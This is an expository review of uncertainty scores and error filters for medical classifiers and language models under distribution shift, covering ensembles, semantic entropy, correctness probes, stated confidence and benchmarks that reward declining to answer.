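Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one on unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its class scores are linear functions of the input. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) uses this to prove that confidence approaches its maximum as an input moves outwards along a straight line in almost any direction. The input eventually stays in one region, where the class scores change at constant and normally different rates. The gap between the highest score and the others therefore keeps widening, and the probability of the top class approaches 1.

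Suppose there are two classes and the log-odds in that outer region are 0.2 times the distance travelled. The highest class probability is then 0.73 at a distance of 5 and 0.99995 at a distance of 50. Temperature scaling with a constant of 2 halves the log-odds, so the network still reaches 0.99995, but at a distance of 100. Hein and colleagues point out that a reject option doesn't catch these inputs either. Their theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range, but a laboratory value with a misplaced decimal point can lie very far out. They also trained networks to give low confidence on images of random noise. This lowered confidence on unrelated photographs too, with little effect on ordinary accuracy.

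*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extended the argument to ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. If one feature grows indefinitely and affects every class score in every member, each member's probabilities settle at fixed values, and so do the highest probability, variance, predictive entropy and mutual information calculated from them. If the members become certain of different classes, uncertainty stays high and the filter discards the case, but if they all become certain of the same class, no cut-off helps. Such agreement may be why corrupted values made the ensembles in the intensive-care study more certain on average. In Ulmer and Cinà's experiments on artificial data, an ensemble trained to have diverse members was less prone to this problem.

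The predictions of ensemble members can also agree because the members were trained on the same data. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that graph neural networks with different starting weights converged to nearly the same function. Their predictions still agreed under covariate shift, even though their errors grew.

More data like the original training data may not help a model with new kinds of input. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* with an example that can be adapted to a hospital. Suppose all the training scans come from machine A, and a certain shadow appears only on scans from machine B. The shadow is either always a sign of disease or always harmless. One labelled scan from machine B that shows the shadow would settle the question, but a million scans from machine A would not. Young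 also analysed a simplified ensemble that fits its training data exactly, and found that its members' disagreement on unfamiliar inputs comes from their random starting weights. The size of that disagreement depends on how widely the engineer spread those weights, not on how much the ensemble has yet to learn.

Disagreement between ensemble members can still be useful in practice. *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets* (2026) cites a benchmark on outlining structures in three-dimensional medical scans, in which this disagreement was the most reliable sign of failure.

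### A pathology network in a second country

Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues (2022), in *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology*, tested uncertainty scores under a shift of realistic size. They trained five networks to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using small patches of microscope slides from two Dutch centres. The Dutch test set had 40,940 patches from 129 slides, and the Swedish test set had 39,354 from 114. Half of the patches in each set showed tumour.

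They produced repeated predictions in three ways: with the ensemble of five, with 50 dropout runs of one network, and with 50 altered copies of each patch (test-time augmentation). From each set of predictions they computed the variance, predictive entropy, mutual information and a score of their own,

*u* = 1 − 2(*s* − 0.5)²

where *s* is the average predicted probability of tumour. As a baseline they put a single network's probability, its softmax score, into the same formula. The table shows the AUROC for detecting wrong predictions when the network reports a tumour at any probability above 0.5. The baseline reached 0.798 on the Dutch patches and 0.779 on the Swedish ones.

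| Score | Dutch: ensemble | Dutch: altered copies | Dutch: dropout | Swedish: ensemble | Swedish: altered copies | Swedish: dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-based (*u*) | 0.818 | 0.807 | 0.626 | 0.791 | 0.788 | 0.622 |
| Variance | 0.824 | 0.812 | 0.627 | 0.768 | 0.764 | 0.590 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.818 | 0.807 | 0.626 | 0.766 | 0.761 | 0.588 |
| Mutual information | 0.828 | 0.816 | 0.626 | 0.769 | 0.768 | 0.592 |

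Monte Carlo dropout did far worse than the single softmax score in both countries. The other two methods slightly beat the baseline on the Dutch patches, but only the mean-based score also beat it on the Swedish patches. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues concluded that this score is more robust to the change of hospital.

With two classes, the mean-based score and predictive entropy must rank all patches identically, because both depend only on the average probability's distance from 0.5. They should therefore have the same AUROC. They do in the Dutch results, for all three methods and at all three decision thresholds tested, but in the Swedish results they differ in all nine comparisons, by 0.024 to 0.034. The Swedish results for the two scores cannot both come from the same predictions on the same patches, so the difference is not a real advantage of one score over the other. The discrepancy also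 leaves open whether the ensemble beat the baseline in Sweden, because the ensemble's AUROC is 0.791 with one score and 0.766 with the other, and the baseline's is 0.779.

The network's accuracy was almost the same in the two countries, at 91.4% and 91.8%, while the baseline's AUROC fell by about 0.02. A hospital that checked only the accuracy on the unfiltered predictions would have missed this small decline.

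Changing the cancer subtype mattered much more. Most breast cancers are ductal, and about a tenth are lobular, which pathologists also find harder to spot. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues compared two groups of Swedish patches, each with 3,480 tumour patches of one subtype and the same 3,480 healthy patches.

| | Ductal | Lobular |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before filtering | 93.9% | 82.3% |
| AUROC for errors, ensemble | 0.842 | 0.678 |
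| AUROC for errors, altered copies | 0.842 | 0.669 |
| AUROC for errors, single softmax score | 0.829 | 0.663 |

Because the healthy patches were the same, the whole difference in accuracy comes from missed tumours. The network missed about 800 more lobular patches than ductal ones, or 23% of the 3,480. The score was also worse at finding these errors. Putting the ensemble's figures into the formula for AUGRC gives average silent-failure rates of 1.1% for the ductal group and 6.3% for the lobular group. The lobular rate is nearly six times as high, although the network made only about three times as many errors in that group. But the lobular patches came from only 14 slides, so a few unusual patients could have influenced the result.

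Two other figures in the study are easy to misread. The abstract reports that the scores detect between 70% and 90% of wrong predictions, but the results are AUROCs, and the share of errors caught depends on the cut-off. The ensemble's AUROC on the Dutch patches rose to 0.891 when only patches with a tumour probability above 0.9 were classified as tumour. But accuracy fell to 87.5%, because tumour patches with probabilities between 0.5 and 0.9 now counted as healthy. Many of these new errors were easy to detect because their probabilities were not far from 0.5.

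### Recent tests of rankings and cut-offs

A change in the data can disrupt the ranking of predictions by uncertainty, so that errors are no longer concentrated among the most uncertain ones. It can also shift the scores without changing the ranking, so that the old cut-off discards too many or too few predictions. Choosing a new cut-off can solve only the second problem.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. One network still ranked Stanford patients well by their probability of fluid in the lungs, with an AUROC above 0.82. But at the old decision threshold, it detected only 0.8% of the Stanford patients with fluid in their lungs, compared with 42.4% at the first hospital.

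The same network's confidence still helped modestly to identify its errors. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the findings it reported were wrong. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence lowered the rate to 42.1%. Chapagai and colleagues also tried adding a measure of whether the network's heat map, which marks the parts of the image that influenced it, was concentrated on the chest. This made error detection worse in Hanoi. At the first hospital, reports with more concentrated maps had been wrong slightly more often, so the combined score treated concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, reports with more concentrated maps were wrong less often.

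Tests on language models show that a cut-off can miss its target on new data. In *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a cut-off on the highest class probability was meant to keep the error rate at or below 10%. On shifted data it failed in 15 of 27 tests with a small model, where the average error rate was 16%, and in 5 with a larger one. A learned uncertainty score reduced the failures to 5 and 3, respectively. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a cut-off fitted to one set of trivia questions let models answer too often on a second set, while a cut-off fitted to the second set made them abstain too often on the first.

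Severe shifts also make the ranking of predictions by confidence less reliable. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) added artificial clouds, blur and sensor noise to satellite images and tested classifiers built on 16 pretrained networks. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% under moderate cloud and 15% under full cloud cover. The benefit of discarding the least confident 10% of predictions shrank towards zero as the image corruption increased, and for a few networks discarding made accuracy slightly worse. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images did not help. Rabanser and Papernot saw the same trend on photographs, where filters fell further below the perfect ordering as corruption increased. The gap also appeared on cancer images from a hospital outside the training data.

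A model's confidence can also fail to reflect missing evidence. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Google's Gemini model became only modestly less confident when it received a third as many frames of each video.

These tests suggest that an uncertainty ranking often still works at a new hospital, though less well, but that a cut-off may not. If the ranking still works, labelled cases from the new hospital can be used to set a new cut-off. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) found that fewer than 50 such cases were too few to guarantee an error rate of 10%. Even with no errors in 25 retained cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is 11%.

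### Scoring the visual evidence

Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *SIEVES*, designed an uncertainty score to carry over to new data. Their system answers questions about images. The answering model has to zoom in and return the parts of the image on which it bases its answer. A smaller model then estimates three probabilities, and their weighted sum is the confidence score:

0.6 × (the answer is correct) + 0.3 × (the crops show the relevant area) + 0.1 × (the crops support the answer)

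Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained the smaller model on images in which the relevant area was already marked. A set of crops counted as correct if it covered at least 75% of that area. Another model judged whether the crops supported the answer, and people agreed with it in 92% of 200 sampled cases. All the training answers came from one open model, and the questions were about photographs and financial documents.

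The researchers tested the score on five other collections of questions, without retraining. For comparison, they trained the same small model to predict only whether the answer was correct. On new questions of the kind used in training, the two did about equally well, with an average coverage of 26.6% and 26.7% over error limits from 1% to 30%. On the five unfamiliar collections, the score with visual evidence reached 27.0% and the comparison model 24.1%. The evidence therefore helped only where the data had changed, and nearly all of that gain came from checking whether the crops showed the relevant area.

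The score also helped with answering models it had not been trained on. With this score, OpenAI's o3 could answer only 11.7% of questions about photographs taken by blind people at an error rate of 20%, but with the comparison score it could answer none.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach calculated these coverages from the test results, so the coverages describe the ranking. In a stricter test, they chose a cut-off on the familiar questions and applied it unchanged to the five new collections. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a discarded one earned nothing. The score with visual evidence averaged 12.2 points per 100 questions, and the comparison score averaged 6.6.

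The transferred cut-off did not always beat answering every question. On one collection of high-resolution photographs, o3 was right 82% of the time, so answering everything would have scored 82 − 2 × 18 = 46 points, but with the cut-off it scored only 17.9. On the photographs taken by blind people, o3 was right only 46.9% of the time. Answering everything there would have scored −59 points, and with the cut-off it scored 6.3. The ranking carried over well, but the cut-off was far too strict for the easier questions.

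### Monitoring a filter in use

Before relying on a filter, a hospital can test it on data from another site or a later period, keeping the model, score and cut-off fixed. It should calculate the results for each site separately. According to *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026), a score can do well on pooled data by recognising the difficult sites. Suppose a classifier errs on 5% of scans at one hospital and 30% at another, and both supply the same number of scans. A score that gives one value to every scan from the first hospital and a higher value to every scan from the second would have an AUROC of 0.72 for detecting errors, although it could not separate errors from correct predictions within either hospital. Even a careful test covers only the changes present in its data, so success at one new hospital does not guarantee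 success at the next, or at the same hospital after it replaces its scanner.

The most direct way to check a filter in use is to label a random sample of the cases it retains. Radiologists already read the discarded cases, but silent failures occur only among the retained ones. In the example at the start of this section, a sample of 100 retained scans would contain about 5 errors at the first hospital and 19 at the second. If the second hospital investigated whenever it found 10 or more errors, it would catch the problem about 99% of the time. The same rule would cause a false alarm at the first hospital about 3% of the time.

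The person who labels the sample should not see the prediction first, since it may influence their reading. The true diagnosis may still take months to emerge, and a random sample can easily miss a problem confined to a small group. If 1% of retained patients have a rare subtype, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them. Sampling more heavily from groups where errors are likely helps, but only for groups that someone has thought to check.

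A separate detector of unfamiliar inputs needs no new labels. It usually measures how far a case lies from the training data in the network's internal features, the numbers from which the network computes the class scores. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, found that most such detectors are worse than the highest class probability at finding ordinary errors, so they combined a detector with that probability. Their detector ignores the directions in which the training images' features vary most, because the class probabilities already reflect these. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance to correctly classified training images of the predicted class.

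They tuned the balance between the detector and the class probability on ordinary images, then tested the combination on shifted ones. It matched or beat the class probability alone in 382 of 385 tests, and the three losses were negligible. The measure was excess AURC, the area between the actual risk-coverage curve and the perfect one. Networks whose confidence was already reliable gained little. The gains were largest when confidence had been a poor guide and on natural changes, such as photographs of objects in unusual positions.

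A detector of this kind can still miss a change that leaves the features almost the same. Lehmann and colleagues found that when images were corrupted, the internal features of networks pretrained on satellite images changed less than those of networks pretrained on ordinary photographs, but accuracy fell just as much. The detector can also flag harmless differences, as the planned admissions in the intensive-care study illustrate, and every false alarm takes up a specialist's time. If the scans look the same but their correct labels have changed, for instance because doctors have adopted a new definition of the disease, a detector that examines only the scans cannot detect the change.

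## Language models that are confidently wrong

A classifier picks from a fixed list of classes, but a language model can word the same answer in many ways. It writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. The simplest uncertainty score for a written answer is the average negative log-probability of its tokens,

score = −(1/*T*) Σₜ log₂ *p*ₜ

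where *T* is the number of tokens and *p*ₜ is the probability the model gave to token *t*. An answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 scores 0.49 bits. This score takes no extra computation, but it mixes doubt about the facts with doubt about the wording. A model might begin its answer with "Paris", "It is" or "The capital", each with a probability of one third. The first token then adds 1.58 bits to the sum, even if the model always goes on to name Paris.

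### Semantic entropy

*Semantic entropy* measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning, regardless of wording. A program gives the model the question several times and groups the answers that have the same meaning. It then calculates the entropy by multiplying each group's share of the answers by minus the base-2 logarithm of that share and adding up the results. In *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of methods for finding false answers, two answers belong to the same group if a second model classifies each as implying the other.

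Suppose a model names the capital of Australia ten times, answering Canberra six times, Sydney three times and Melbourne once. Semantic entropy is 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 1.3 bits. If all ten answers are Sydney, there is only one group and semantic entropy is 0 bits, the same as for ten correct answers.

The method therefore catches errors that vary from one attempt to the next. For example, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Their semantic entropy is 1.58 bits, the highest possible with three samples. According to *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026), the original paper on semantic entropy already treated confidently wrong answers as a separate problem. The 2026 paper also found that in 16% to 47% of wrong answers, depending on the model, the correct answer had a probability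 of at least 0.2 when the model settled on the wrong one. If samples follow a probability of 0.2, a set of ten will include at least one correct answer about 89% of the time, and semantic entropy will then be above 0.

The result also depends on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. *HACK* (2025) found confident errors at a temperature of 1 and even more at 0.5. A cut-off on semantic entropy is therefore valid only for the temperature and number of samples used to set it.

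### Four small models and a risk floor

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested such filters on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They used 1,000 questions from each of three collections, TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions without the answer options). Each model answered each question once at a low temperature and ten times at a temperature of 1. Another language model marked the low-temperature answer as right or wrong, and the other ten were used to compute semantic entropy. They trained on 70% of the questions, set the cut-offs on 15% and tested on the other 15%.

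Many of Qwen3 4B's answers to TriviaQA questions had a semantic entropy of almost 0, and these included both right and wrong answers. No cut-off can separate the right ones from the wrong ones. With ten samples, the lowest entropy above 0 is 0.47 bits, which occurs when nine samples agree and one differs. Every cut-off from 0 to just under 0.47 bits therefore keeps all the unanimous answers, and the only stricter option is to discard everything.

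The error rate among unanimous answers, which have a semantic entropy of 0, sets a *risk floor*. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers are unanimous, and 60 of the 400 are wrong. The selective risk is then 15% at the strictest usable cut-off, so a hospital that wants 5% cannot reach it with this score. The floor can be much higher. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong.

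Phillips and colleagues illustrate the floor on the error rate with Ministral 8B on BioASQ. With the entropy-based scores, among which they count average negative log-probability, the error rate did not fall to 15% unless the system answered almost nothing. When they set a strict target, the error rate on the test questions stayed well above it. They had chosen the loosest cut-off that met the target on about 150 calibration questions, with no margin for chance. If 20 calibration answers pass the cut-off and the true error rate is 15%, there is an 18% chance of seeing at most one error. The cut-off then seems to achieve an error rate of 5% or less, but the rate on new questions is still about 15%.

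To measure such misses, they define the *target calibration error* as

average over targets α of |*R*(α) − α|

where *R*(α) is the error rate on the test questions when the cut-off is set for a target of α. They used targets from 5% to 30%. If a filter aims for 5%, 10% and 20% and achieves 12%, 14% and 19%, it misses by 7, 4 and 1 percentage points, so its target calibration error is 4 points. The measure treats an error rate below the target as just as bad as one above it.

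Target calibration error also needs careful interpretation when a filter discards every answer, because Phillips and colleagues then substitute the model's unfiltered error rate. On MedicalQA, six of the seven scores they tried with Gemma 3 4B have the same target calibration error of 65.7 points, apparently for this reason. If so, the high figure doesn't reflect silent failures, because the filters let no answers through.

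### Adding a correctness probe

Because entropy cannot rank answers within the unanimous group, Phillips and colleagues added a *correctness probe*. This is a simple classifier that uses the model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes internally, to predict whether its answer will be right. The probe takes the activations from the end of the question, before the model starts to answer. A second classifier then combines the probe's prediction with an entropy score. Among Qwen's unanimous answers, the probe often gave the wrong ones a higher risk.

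The table shows each score's AUROC for detecting wrong answers on TriviaQA.

| Model | Share of answers right | Semantic entropy | Probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2% | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.3% | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.6% | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 71.5% | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

Combining the probe with semantic entropy worked best for Qwen and Gemma, but semantic entropy alone was better for Llama and Ministral. Phillips and colleagues conclude that adding the probe generally helps, but their detailed results support this mainly for the scores that take less compute. Adding the probe to average negative log-probability improved AUROC in 10 of the 12 pairings of model and question set, but adding it to semantic entropy improved AUROC in only 5. Many of these differences are small for a test of about 150 questions.

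Better detection did not always bring the error rate closer to the target. For Qwen on TriviaQA, adding the probe to semantic entropy raised AUROC from 0.844 to 0.910, but it also raised the target calibration error from 4.5 to 7.7 points. For Ministral on BioASQ, adding the probe to average negative log-probability reduced the target calibration error from 18.7 to 7.0 points, but adding it to semantic entropy reduced that error only from 7.1 to 6.1.

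One possible cause is that the second classifier was trained on the same questions as the probe, so it may give the probe too much weight. Phillips and colleagues expect this bias to be mild, but fitting the combination on separate questions would avoid it.

The clearest exception was MedicalQA, where the models answered only 17% to 23% of the questions correctly. Adding the probe to semantic entropy lowered Ministral's AUROC there from 0.772 to 0.628 and raised its target calibration error from 19.6 to 53.2 points. When a model is this inaccurate, meeting a strict error target means discarding most of its answers. If 30 of 150 answers are right, even with a perfect uncertainty score, only 42 can be kept without exceeding an error rate of 30%, so improving the model would help more on such questions than improving the filter.

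The probe also has practical drawbacks. It needs labelled answers, about 700 for each model and question set in this study, whereas semantic entropy needs labels only to set the cut-off. It needs access to the model's activations, which companies that offer a model only over the internet do not normally provide. The probe runs before the model answers, but combining it with semantic entropy still requires the ten samples.

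### Wrong answers that repeat

Larger models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain may be harder to detect. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 answers to each question that a model had got wrong. They called an error *self-consistent* if all 15 had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples were much rarer in the larger models, while self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common.

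They then tested how well different scores distinguish each kind of error from correct answers, using four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

| Score | AUROC, varying errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| Probe on the same model | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.75 to 0.86 |
| Probes on two models | 0.89 to 0.98 | 0.81 to 0.93 |

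Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors almost by definition, since the samples agree on the wrong answer. The probe's weaker results are more informative because they suggest that these errors also resemble correct answers inside the network.

The last row adds a second probe, which uses the activations of a different model as it reads the answer. This helped in every test, probably because different models often make different errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases.

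Agreement between models does not prove that an answer is correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong options on difficult science questions more often than expected by chance. The main experiment sampled 50 answers per question. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Its overall error rate was 52%, so discarding the other 23% of answers lowered the error rate by only about 4 percentage points.

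Developers train a *base model* to predict text, then use *post-training* to make it follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. This second stage may contribute to the problem. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), semantic entropy detected errors with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51 in instruction-tuned ones. In the post-trained models, 68.4% of confident errors were rigid, with the same invented name appearing in repeated samples. But at least three of the four models that Phillips and colleagues tested were instruction-tuned, and semantic entropy still worked well for them on TriviaQA. The confident errors in *The Alignment Paradox* were concentrated on obscure subjects, which may explain part of the difference.

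Current models also repeat many of their failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture, and ran each task six times. The share of tasks that a model solves in one attempt and the share it solves in at least one of four together show how often a first failure is followed by three more.

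| Model | Right in one attempt | Right at least once in four | Three more failures after a first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | about 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | about 71% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | about 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | about 52% |

The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is based on only about a dozen tasks. A model that fails a task repeatedly may also give different wrong answers. If it counts five mugs in one attempt and six in the next, both counts may be wrong, but semantic entropy is above 0, so a filter could discard the answer. Kelly and colleagues did not measure how often the wrong answers matched, so their results do not show how well semantic entropy would work on these models. Neither do the detection figures from Phillips and Tan, which come from models with at most 14 billion parameters.

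When a model's samples agree on a false answer, a check against outside evidence can still expose it. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) used a language model to split each scientific claim into conditions that must hold for it to be true. A separate model then rated how strongly the available texts supported or contradicted each condition. The confidence score was the largest difference between support and contradiction among the critical conditions. Discarding low-confidence answers substantially reduced errors at moderate coverage for six models, including proprietary ones. But because the score uses only the largest difference, confidence is high even when the texts strongly support one condition and do not mention another.

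### Asking the model how sure it is

A program can also ask a language model to state its confidence as a number. This works without access to token probabilities or activations, but the numbers can be misleading. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies, and some of the tasks buried the evidence. Under the paper's original scoring, the models stated confidence above 80 out of 100 for 120 of their 167 wrong answers on these tasks, or 72%. A provisional review of the scoring reduced the share to about 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol rated its confidence between 90 and 100 for almost all its answers, so a cut-off could do little to separate them. Claude Fable 5's ratings varied more.

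The same models behaved differently in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), which asked them to match texts to their writers' ages. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 63% of the time and stated an average confidence of 64%. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, as it was right 94% of the time but stated an average confidence of 67%. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was right 25% of the time and stated 86%. The task was narrow, with only three items, but the contrast for GPT-5.6 Sol is a reason not to reuse a cut-off on stated confidence from one task in another. A filter also depends on how confidence ranks the answers, and GPT-5.6 Sol's matching averages do not show that its wrong answers would rank lowest.

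Models also express doubt in words. Kelly and colleagues found that Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives on 39% of the tasks they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. They did not check correct answers for hedging, so it is unclear whether a filter could use it to find errors.

### Benchmarks that reward declining

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always has a better expected score than declining to answer. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that this scoring encourages overconfidence and that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards can also worsen calibration.

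*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and a declined question counts as zero. A model maximises this score by answering whenever it has a better than even chance of being right, which is Chow's rule with a discarded answer counted as half an error. This 50% cut-off is far too lenient for a hospital that wants 95% of answers to be right.

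When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, even the best models scored just above 0. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a later version that leaves out questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 on it with 79% of its answers right, so it gets about 12% wrong and declines or only partly answers the other 9%. If those 9% count as discarded, coverage is 91% and the selective risk is about 13%.

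The benchmark also reports a *hallucination rate*, which has a different denominator. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined. For Claude Fable 5.2, the figures above imply a rate of about 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4%, but a low rate does not guarantee reliable answers. For example, a model that gets 5% of the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 8% answers 7.6% of all questions wrongly, so 60% of its answers are wrong.

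A new version of a model can change how often it declines to answer. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 answered more often when uncertain than Opus 4.8 had, which raised its hallucination rate by 14 percentage points to 50%. Its score on the benchmark still improved by 7 points. A filter built for the older version would receive more doubtful answers, and its cut-off might let too many of them through.

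Questions that the model declines to answer can also distort the filter. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that "I don't know" has low entropy when a model has learned to say it. Ten such replies to a question form one group with a semantic entropy of 0, so the filter ranks them among the most certain answers. The program should therefore count declined questions as discarded before it computes coverage or sets a cut-off.
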